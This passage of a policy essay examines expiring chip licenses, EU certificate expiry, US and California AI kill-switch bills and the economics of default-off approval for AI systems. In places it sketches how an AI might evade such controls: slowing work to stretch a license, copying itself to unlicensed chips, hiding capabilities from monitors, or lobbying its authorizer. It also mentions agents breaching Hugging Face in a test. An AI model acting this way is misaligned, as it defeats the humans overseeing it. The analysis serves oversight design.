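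Machines have to issue licenses that need renewing almost continuously. Even Petrie's slower 2025 design would produce far too many requests for people to handle. One of its calculations assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development. Under its proposal, renewals could be automatic in normal conditions, with officials stepping in to deny them when risks are high.

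Automatic renewal has the same flaw as the script that signs every Monday, since the chips would keep working even if everyone at the regulator stopped paying attention. It would still let officials shut down hidden chips in an emergency, which no ordinary emergency stop can do. To make it a dead-man's switch for human approval, the regulator would need the two-clock arrangement, in which a person regularly renews the signing computers' own permission.

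### Time or computation

A license can expire at a set time or after a set amount of use. The weekly permission that ends at noon on Monday expires at a set time, so the checker needs a trustworthy clock that keeps running when the chip has no power. Petrie's designs need no such clock because the chip counts its own activity, measured in clock cycles in the 2024 version and in operations in the 2025 version.

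The 2024 paper gives three reasons for preferring clock cycles. They track how long a chip is switched on, which is simple to write rules about. All AI chips can count them. A chip also probably has several internal clocks, which it can compare to detect interference.

Suppose a license covers seven days of full use, the chip's clock runs at a steady speed, and no further license arrives. How long the chip can go on depends on what the license counts:

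| What the chip does | License counts calendar time | License counts clock cycles | License counts operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at full capacity | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Works at a tenth of capacity | 7 days | 7 days | 70 days |
| Stays on but does nothing | 7 days | 7 days | No limit |
| Loses power after 2 days, then restarts | 5 more days | Stops at once | Stops at once |

The last row assumes that the owner has no spare license and that a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off, as in Petrie's rule.

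A license that allows a fixed number of operations does not limit how many days a chip can run. An AI system that expected its authorizers to refuse renewal could stretch its last license by working slowly while it waited for them to change their minds. A license that expires on a fixed date is better for a system that might try to outlast a refusal.

Counting operations makes more sense for limiting large training runs, because training a model takes a roughly predictable amount of computation. But that amount falls as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, a license for a fixed number of operations would, after two years, cover training that had originally needed more than six times as many.

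A license could also expire on a set date or after a set number of operations, whichever came first. O'Gara and colleagues recommend metering several quantities anyway, partly because someone who tampered with one meter would then have to alter the others to match.

### Hackers, governments and customers

Petrie (2025) notes that a thief who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licenses, and a saboteur who destroyed them could permanently disable every chip. He proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign. These precautions are sensible, though each extra backup creates another copy of the keys that could be stolen.

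Governments are a harder problem, because they might misuse the switch without breaking into anything. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally skeptical of technology regulation, made this case in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, soon after the RAND and CNAS reports came out. He says foreign buyers would fear that Washington could shut down their computers, and points out that US officials have raised the same worry about China, over connected cars and the cranes at American ports. O'Gara and colleagues, who favor research on these mechanisms, also warn that regulators with too much power over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom.

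CNAS replies that its scheme requires no secret monitoring and no "back doors". That addresses customers' fear of spying but not their fear of losing use of the chips, because an operating license is designed so that renewal can be refused.

The more promising reply is to share the decision among governments. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests, for example, requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. As with signers inside one company, requiring more signatures makes it harder to steal enough keys but easier to shut down the chips by refusing to sign. If *k* of *n* regulators must sign each renewal, a thief needs *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can stop the chips by refusing.

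If nine national regulators share control and two-thirds of them must approve each license, a thief would need six keys to forge one, but any four governments could shut everyone down by withholding approval. Ansari reports that people have proposed shared control in outline but nobody has designed it in detail, and thinks many states would refuse a switch that someone else controls.

Castro also expects the feature to cost American companies sales, since it adds nothing for customers and may push them to foreign suppliers. Later events partly support this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while US lawmakers were calling for location tracking in exported chips. The next month, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

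Supporters of the idea would offer chipmakers access to markets to make up for the lost trust. CNAS proposed promising companies that they could sell to certain customers if their chips had the required features, and a second report, CNAS (2024), published that December, recommended exempting such chips from new export restrictions. A Chinese buyer who otherwise could not get the chip might accept one that needs renewals, but a German or Japanese buyer who can already get an unrestricted chip does not have that reason to accept it.

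Companies already sell chips that they can unlock remotely. Intel On Demand, which Ansari, Al Ramiah and O'Gara and their colleagues all cite as a precedent, lets customers pay to switch on extra features in Intel's server processors. But a customer who doesn't pay still has a working processor, so Intel's experience is little evidence of whether people would buy one that stops working when its license expires.

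In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired license would slow to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping. The owner could still save work and request a new license. But 100,000 chips running at 1 percent would do the work of 1,000, which could be enough to keep a dangerous model running for a small group of users.

### Old chips and copied models

A switch built into new chips cannot shut down old ones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chips without the feature are entering use in growing numbers, and that every year of delay adds to the uncontrolled stock. They therefore think methods that work on existing chips are especially valuable. Ansari cites an estimate that new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough after the 18 months to four years of development.

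The old chips would matter less as total computing power grew. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, the older chips would hold half of the computing power after 10 months, a quarter after 20, and about 6 percent after 40. That would soon make it hard to train a frontier model on them, but they could still run a model that someone had already trained. A manufacturer outside the agreement could also keep making chips without the switch, and Castro argues that China is quickly developing its own supply.

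The basic designs also license a chip to run any model, whereas the weekly permission described earlier covers one version of one AI system. If the authorizer loses trust in one model, refusing the license stops every model on those chips, including harmless ones, while granting it lets the owner run the distrusted model. Petrie suggests that later licenses could cover only particular model weights.

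Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a related idea called model locking. The chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and only approved chips can decrypt and run them, so a thief could not use the encrypted file alone. This does not stop the company that trained the model from misusing it on its own approved chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate of one to five years to develop the technique.

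Without model locking, a lapse in the operator's licenses stops only the copies running on its own licensed chips. A stolen copy on another company's licensed chips keeps running until that company's licenses lapse, which may never happen if the company stays in good standing. A license lapse never stops a copy on old or unlicensed chips. If the developer has published the weights, there may be copies in all of these places, and no license decision can stop them all. An AI system that copied itself out of a licensed data center would have good reason to look for old chips.

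The practical answer for now is to keep copies of a model from getting out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that monitoring every running copy is difficult because an inspector would have to know about all of them. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. An expiring license fits this plan well because it would let the authorizer shut down the one place where the model is supposed to be.

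Even perfect security would not stop somebody else from training a similar model. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND analysis, models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, which steadily gives more people a reason to acquire it. Refusing a chip license might therefore keep a capability scarce for a few years, until rivals can reproduce it on hardware that needs no license.

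### What Nvidia and Congress have done

US lawmakers have moved toward tracking where chips are, but they do not yet require chips to stop working without a license. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about chips that had gone astray, and the department would study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

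The bill advanced late in the year amid bipartisan criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed in early December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense package. Congress still had to pass the package.

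Nvidia has accepted some tracking of its chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built optional software to show which country a chip was running in. Such tracking differs from a license requirement because the chip still runs by default.

A later rule could change that by disabling any chip that failed to prove its location. Ansari describes such a proposal, called region locking. It would be a dead-man's switch, but it would detect only whether a chip had moved, so a chip running a dangerous AI system in an approved building would pass every check.

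### Who signs, and on what grounds

Petrie's 2025 paper does not cover the decision about who gets a license, though a footnote names national regulators, or countries that have joined an international agreement, as possible authorizers. The 2024 paper also leaves the choice of authorizer open, but advises against chip manufacturers, which might hesitate to refuse a license for fear of bad publicity. CNAS would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to renew an operating license. In Aguirre's scheme, the default governor is the company that sells the chips, although several governors could share the job.

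O'Gara and colleagues treat how to issue licenses as mainly a policy question. They also leave open how much computation a license should cover, noting that smaller amounts would mean more frequent renewals, which would have benefits and drawbacks for whoever governs the chips.

The 2024 paper describes license applications in the most detail. The chip's owner would send the regulator a list of chip identifiers, perhaps by email or through a website, and the regulator might also ask for the owner's identity and the chips' location and purpose. If the owner was entitled to use the chips, the regulator would sign the license. The regulator would not learn from this information how the AI system running on the chips behaves.

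## Expiring permission for AI in law and company practice

A law could put an end date on an AI system instead of on the chips it runs on, and require the developer to show every year or every few years that the system is still acceptable. Almost no AI law does this. Most rules that governments have passed or proposed let a system run until an official or the company decides to stop it. The main exception is a provision on certificates in the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't cover most of the systems that dead-man's switch proposals are meant to control.

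### The EU's expiring certificates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to those it classes as high-risk. These are either AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices (Annex I), or AI for sensitive uses, including biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must show that the system meets requirements such as those for risk management, data quality and human oversight. Some systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which issues a certificate if the system passes.

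According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, every such certificate lasts for the period written on it, which can be at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The provider can ask for an extension, subject to the same limits, but the notified body can grant it only after reassessing the system. If the provider doesn't ask, the certificate expires. Any supplement to a certificate expires with it.

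Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate expires unless a notified body reassesses the system and agrees to renew it. The notified body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix it by a set deadline.

Few AI systems need the certificate, however. Under Article 43, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so a hiring or credit-scoring tool has no certificate to expire. Biometric systems need one unless their providers have fully applied the official technical standards and choose self-assessment. General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT come under a separate chapter of the Act. Their providers must document the models and, for the most capable ones, assess risks and report incidents, but they don't have to renew a certificate to keep offering them.

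Whether an Annex I product needs a certificate depends on the older product law. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that classifications based on those laws take too little account of risks specific to AI, and they question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems at all. Lawmakers who extended Article 44 to more systems would also have to improve the assessment, or each renewal would repeat a weak test.

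An expired certificate also does not stop a system from running. The provider can no longer legally put more copies on the market, but copies already in use do not check the certificate and will keep working. They stop only if the provider withdraws them or an official notices the lapse and orders them stopped. Chip licenses would close this gap by making systems shut down by default when permission expires.

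A four-year certificate lasts about 200 times as long as the weekly permission described earlier, and an AI system can change a lot in that time. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider planned them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The provider also first judges whether a change is substantial, and has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't.

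Article 36 contains something like a grace period for certificates whose notified body has lost its official status. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, such a certificate can stay provisionally valid if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also take over responsibility in writing and complete its assessment within 12 months. The authority may extend the provisional validity by three months at a time, for up to 12 months in total. Each of these steps requires somebody to act, unlike the licensing rules that keep an old license in force while an agency considers a late renewal.

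Nobody yet knows how well Article 44 works. The *Article 44* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of August 2, 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. A biometric system certified in December 2027 for the full four years would not need renewal until December 2031, and a product certified in August 2028 for five years would not need it until August 2033. Some providers may get certificates early, and some assessors may issue shorter ones, but there will be few renewal decisions to study before the 2030s.

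The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has a similar five-year limit on certificates, with extension after reassessment. It also required manufacturers to replace certificates issued under the previous rules by May 2024. There were too few notified bodies, the organizations that assess devices, to meet that deadline. In 2023 the EU moved it to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, and kept many of the old certificates valid in the meantime. Letting them lapse would have taken devices away from hospitals because of a backlog in assessments. A legislature that sets an expiry date for AI without enough assessors is likely to face the same choice and extend its deadline too.

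### Shutdown powers that wait for someone to use them

In the United States, most of the attention has gone to emergency stops. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to build and maintain the means to stop their systems, and would carry out any order themselves. They would need to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, cut computing power, disable single capabilities or shut down the whole model. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, so they might restrict access first. They could also require a company to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system, much like the weaker fallback model that would reduce the disruption from a lapse in permission.

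Under the bill, the events that would allow an order include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions or capabilities from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. An AI system would try to conceal several of these events, and if it hid its capabilities successfully, nobody would know that the condition for shutting it down had been met.

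Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A weekly permission that was not renewed would expire before that deadline, even if nobody reported the incident.

The bill also leaves out incidents like the recent breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to outsiders. The agents broke in during an internal test, using an unreleased model. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and press accounts present it as a response. But the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain why it leaves out such incidents.

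A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company just meeting the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue from the system, that would be about 15 times the system's daily revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in nearly $55 million a day and could pay the fine. A law that made permission expire would have the same problem, because a fine for running without permission deters a company only if it costs more than stopping.

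On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when every bill that has not become law expires. If that fails, he can reintroduce it with more influence as the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety laws, but says divided government makes the laws' scope and timing uncertain.

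Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, blocking the request, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

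Paul's worry about scope applies more strongly to expiring permission than to Kennedy's bill. A kill switch on prescription software costs little once built and may sit unused for years. An expiring permission would require reviewing the same software every period, and doctors would lose it if nobody did the review. A default-off law therefore needs a narrow scope, such as the Kill Switch Act's limit to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing.

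California has considered the idea longest. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On September 18, 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, he signed an executive order on the same subject. The order asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by November 16, but did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

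The resulting report recommends that the state be able to stop a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, before any court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. This keeps the burden of justification on those who want to shut the system down.

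CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the kill-switch power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and a dead-man's switch would need the same test.

None of this is law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills the legislature had not yet passed. Legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that all bills from the previous session died on November 30. The new legislature meets briefly on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, the day Newsom's successor,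 Xavier Becerra, takes office. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Who needs authority when nobody acts

Under all of these proposals, anyone who wants to stop an AI system needs the legal authority to do it, and California's officials currently have none. Some authority may not be enough if it covers the wrong thing. The June order against Claude Fable 5, for example, covered only foreign nationals, although American users could have used the same jailbreak.

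A default-off rule reverses this. The company needs someone with authority to approve the next period, so any gap in the law, vacancy in the agency or delay in court works against the company. The system stops unless the company satisfies officials that it may continue, so officials who are uncertain don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause work on large AI systems across the whole industry at once. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, or deploying an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The threshold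 for a covered system is 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation.

Companies facing new regulation usually benefit from delay, because they can carry on while the agency hires people and drafts rules. Under this bill, AI companies would instead want the department running as soon as possible, and would have good reason to lobby for quick appointments and lenient rules. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by holding up nominations. But the pause would happen only once, and afterward a covered system would need periodic renewal only if the new rules required it. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

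People have often proposed licensing AI developers, but usually with licenses that don't expire. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the license. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime later that year. Under a license that lasts until an agency revokes it, AI work continues by default, because the agency must build a case to stop it. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard.

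A proposed California ballot initiative comes closer to a fixed term. It would create a seven-member AI Safety Commission, according to the Attorney General of California's February summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). Companies that develop or control advanced AI would submit plans for protecting people against harms including job losses and loss of human control. California's Legislative Analyst's Office says the commission would review those plans and issue, modify or revoke annual certifications.

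Under the initiative, a company would need to renew its certificate every year, but it would only notify the commission before expanding what its AI can do. The commission could delay an expansion only in limited circumstances, and if it did nothing, the expansion would presumably go ahead, even though expanding is the riskier step. The certificate's force would depend on what a company may do without one. If the company could keep operating and pay a penalty, missing the renewal would just be an extra cost.

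Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, but an audit works as a renewal only if missing or failing it ends a permission to operate. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) groups Illinois's law with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Laws of this type don't issue permission to operate, so missing an audit can't end it. The state can pursue the company for breaking the law, but the models keep running in the meantime.

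Congress could also limit what states do next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. A state could make permission to run an AI system expire unless the system passes a new audit only if Congress adopted that version or passed no law on the subject.

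| Rule | If nobody acts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU certificates under Article 44 | The certificate runs out, but copies in use keep working | Adopted, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The system keeps running | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The system keeps running | Fast-track request blocked on September 16 |
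| California's proposed shutdown power | The system keeps running | Recommended, with bills drafted but not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Covered training stays banned | In House and Senate committees |
| California AI Safety Commission | The annual certificate runs out | A proposed initiative, given its official title in February |

### OpenAI's rules for itself

Companies can make pausing the default without waiting for a law, as OpenAI did when it gave its staff 30 minutes to identify a false alarm or pause the flagged activity. In effect, the alarm gives the activity a short permission to continue, which ends unless somebody finds a good reason to extend it. This is stricter than a heartbeat because staff must identify a false alarm, not merely confirm that they are at their desks.

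Software could make the pause automatic 30 minutes after an alarm unless two people had signed a statement explaining why the alarm was false. But the rule would still depend on the monitor to raise the alarm. A team that had to investigate dozens of false alarms a day, each within half an hour, would want fewer of them, so the rule would also give the team a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

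In September 2026, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to produce safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Training would then stop by default, even if no alarm had been raised, unless the developer had an acceptable case.

Letting permission expire is less disruptive during training than after release. A half-trained model has no customers to cut off, as O2's were when its certificate expired, and its developer can save the weights and resume later. The equipment would sit idle, however. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a stopped run wastes $4.8 million a day. That is small compared with the cost of shutting down a public service, but large enough that managers would press for a quick decision on renewal.

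A requirement for safety cases works as a dead-man's switch only if each acceptance expires. A case accepted at the start of a training run might be out of date halfway through, because models gain abilities as they train. The regulator could make each acceptance cover a fixed amount of computation, like a chip license that counts operations, and require new evidence before approving more.

Governments can loosen such a requirement over time, as Britain did for offshore oil and gas. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to have a safety case that the regulator had accepted. The 1992 rules made operators resubmit it every three years. In 2005, the government replaced resubmission with a thorough review that operators carry out themselves at least every five years. An operator still needs an accepted safety case to run a platform,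 but the acceptance no longer expires.

Because the developer writes the safety case, who accepts it matters as much as when that acceptance expires. An employee of the developer would be weighing the case against her employer's $4.8 million a day. An outside auditor has a milder conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The EU's rules for biometric systems have the same weakness, since a provider can generally choose its own notified body. California's November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence.

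## What a persuader must achieve when shutdown is the default

A developer who writes a safety case is trying to persuade one person, or a few people, to accept it. Others who want the AI system to keep running, such as a sales manager or a customer who depends on it, may also try to influence the authorizer, and so might the system itself. Making shutdown the default changes what all these persuaders must achieve.

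When shutdown is the default, a persuader who wants the system to keep running must get the authorizer to sign a valid renewal before the permission and any grace period run out. If doubt, delay or distraction stops her from signing, the system switches off. Under default-on, the system keeps running if she feels unsure, waits for one more report or is busy with something else when the warning signs appear, so the persuader doesn't have to convince her that it is safe. Someone who wants the system off must get her to act under default-on, but only needs her not to renew under default-off.

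| Goal | Under default-on | Under default-off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | Prevent an order to stop | Obtain a signature before the deadline |
| Get the system switched off | Obtain an order to stop | Prevent a signature until the deadline passes |

The intuitive argument for shutdown by default is that persuading someone not to act usually looks easier than persuading them to act. Whether this argument holds depends on how the authorizer makes her decisions.

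### When the default makes no difference

Imagine an authorizer who reads everything and always decides before the deadline. She also has a fixed standard of proof, meaning a minimum probability that the system is safe, below which she won't let it run. She could arrive at a standard by weighing the two mistakes she might make. Suppose that stopping a safe system costs C and running an unsafe one costs H. If p is the probability that the system is safe, running it is the better bet when

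pC > (1 − p)H, which means p > H / (H + C).

If running an unsafe system would do nine times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the overseer requires at least a 90 percent probability that the system is safe before she lets it run. This threshold is the same whether the system stops or keeps running when she does nothing. If she thinks the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, she lets the permission lapse under default-off and orders a stop under default-on, so it stops in both cases. If she thinks it is 95 percent likely to be safe, she renews permission under default-off and does nothing under default-on, so it runs in both cases.

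Shutdown by default often seems stricter because its supporters change the standard along with the default. California's proposed shutdown power, for example, would require compelling evidence of grave danger. If "compelling" meant a 90 percent probability of danger, any system with more than a 10 percent chance of being safe could keep running. A renewal rule might instead require 90 percent confidence that the system is safe. An official who put the chance of safety at 30 percent would leave the system running under the first rule and stop it under the second, because the standards differ. A legislature could combine either standard with either default.

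*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much the standard of proof matters when somebody else controls the evidence. The two economists ask how often a prosecutor can persuade a perfectly rational judge who knows that he chose the evidence to influence her. Both initially believe that the defendant is 30 percent likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses, but he must report the results honestly.

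The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that is 30 percent likely to be safe and an authorizer who renews only if that probability is at least 50 percent. Without evidence, she would refuse to renew. A perfect test would get renewal 30 percent of the time, but the persuader can do better with a test that passes every safe system and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 such systems, all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes is therefore 50 percent likely to be safe, which just meets her standard. She renews 60 percent of the time, although she knows that 70 percent of these systems are unsafe and that the persuader designed the test to win her approval.

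If her standard is 0.9, the test can let through only about three unsafe systems along with the 30 safe ones, and the chance of renewal falls to 1/3. In general, when the starting probability is below the standard, the highest chance of renewal a persuader can achieve is the starting probability divided by the standard. This limit exists because a rational person's beliefs after a test must average to her belief before it. A persuader can arrange for her belief to be 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and zero in the rest, but the average has to stay at 0.3.

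Kamenica and Gentzkow also use the term "default action", but they mean what the judge would do without further evidence. By that definition, this authorizer's default action is to stop the system, even if the machine is default-on.

The ceiling holds only if the persuader reports whatever the test shows and the authorizer knows how the test works. A company that ran five tests and reported the best one could exceed the ceiling if the authorizer believed it had run only one. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers who could use private information to select a sample, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

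Evidence is only one way to get a signature. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. His model with Gentzkow covers only information. A persuader could also offer the authorizer a job, threaten her, or fill in the renewal form so that she only has to sign it. The default works by making one outcome easier than the other, so it matters little to someone who always makes the effort.

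### When the authorizer may not be paying attention

Real authorizers take vacations and have other work. Let *a* be the probability that the authorizer gives the decision her attention before the deadline, and *r* the probability that, having done so, she lets the system run. Let *s* be the probability that an inattentive authorizer signs anyway, perhaps out of habit. The probability that the system continues is

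- (1 − *a*) + *ar* under default-on, and
- *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s* under default-off.

The difference between the two probabilities of continuing is (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), so reversing the default matters only when the authorizer is inattentive and doesn't sign. If she attends 80 percent of the time, approves 60 percent of what she examines, and never signs a renewal she hasn't examined (*s* = 0), the system continues with probability 0.68 under default-on and 0.48 under default-off. If she signs half of the renewals she hasn't examined, the default-off probability rises to 0.58. If she signs all of them, it reaches 0.68 and default-off no longer has an advantage.

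The 20 points come from both safe and unsafe systems, because an authorizer who isn't looking can't tell them apart. The next table combines the formula with the persuader's best test from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, again assuming the authorizer looks 80 percent of the time and never signs without looking.

| Default and standard of proof | A safe system continues | An unsafe system continues |
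|---|---|---|
| Default-on, 0.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Default-off, 0.5 | 80% | 34% |
| Default-on, 0.9 | 100% | 24% |
| Default-off, 0.9 | 80% | 4% |

In this example, raising the standard stops more unsafe systems than reversing the default does, and it stops no safe ones. This is partly because the persuader's test in the example never fails a safe system. Real tests sometimes do, and a high standard would then stop some safe systems too. Still, a lawmaker who could make only one of the two changes would have to think hard before choosing to reverse the default. Making both changes leaves an unsafe system a 4 percent chance of continuing, but it also stops one safe system in five because nobody looked at it.

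Reversing the default also changes whether a persuader wants the authorizer to attend. Suppose a persuader can keep her so busy that her chance of attending falls from 80 to 50 percent. Under default-on, with *r* still at 0.6, this raises the system's chance of continuing from 0.68 to 0.80. Under default-off, if she never signs without looking, it lowers the chance from 0.48 to 0.30. The company therefore has a reason to make sure she opens the file, schedules the meeting and asks her questions in time. This incentive may be the most useful feature of default-off, since the company usually knows the most about the system.

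That incentive disappears if she signs too easily. If she signs 90 percent of the time when inattentive but only 60 percent when attentive, distracting her helps the persuader again. Cutting the chance that she is paying attention from 80 to 50 percent would raise the chance of renewal from 66 to 75 percent.

### What experiments on defaults have found

The formula assumes that the default affects only people who aren't paying attention. Experiments suggest that it also influences some people who are.

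*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-in choice, in which people got something only if they acted, with an opt-out choice, in which they got it unless they acted. For example, a form can make people organ donors only if they tick a box, or unless they tick one. People were more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points.

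The effect varied widely around this average. In 46 of the 58 datasets the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two, people moved away from it. The researchers checked whether journals had left out disappointing results and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, although such checks are less reliable when results vary this much. Defaults had more influence on consumer choices and less on environmental ones. They also worked better when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

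An authorizer who understands the rules might take default-off as a sign that lawmakers want caution. In a doubtful case, she might then refuse to renew a system that she would have let keep running under default-on. She is less likely to see default-off that way if everyone around her treats renewal as a formality.

In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) dispute the idea that defaults are a powerful, law-like force, citing the same variation between studies. They suspected that decision time was one reason for the variation. In their four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, a default in favor of acting had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. This agrees with the formula, in which reversing the default matters for a hurried authorizer and hardly at all for one with enough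 time to think.

The studies in the meta-analysis covered choices such as whether to donate organs or join a retirement plan. An authorizer, by contrast, decides on behalf of other people and knows that others will judge the result, and someone may be trying to persuade her. The meta-analysis also left out studies that compared a default with a forced choice, so it can't show how either default would perform relative to a rule that required the authorizer to answer yes or no.

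A renewal has two status quos, because the system is already running but will shut down if nobody acts. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 economics students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, some students had inherited money and had to choose an investment, while others had inherited a portfolio already invested in one of the options and could keep it or switch at no significant cost. Students favored an option more when they already had it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that an effect of this size would turn a tied election into a 59 to 41 percent win for the incumbent. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference. In *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021), Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions with samples of 311 and 316 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three,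 but not in the one about the color of a wagon.

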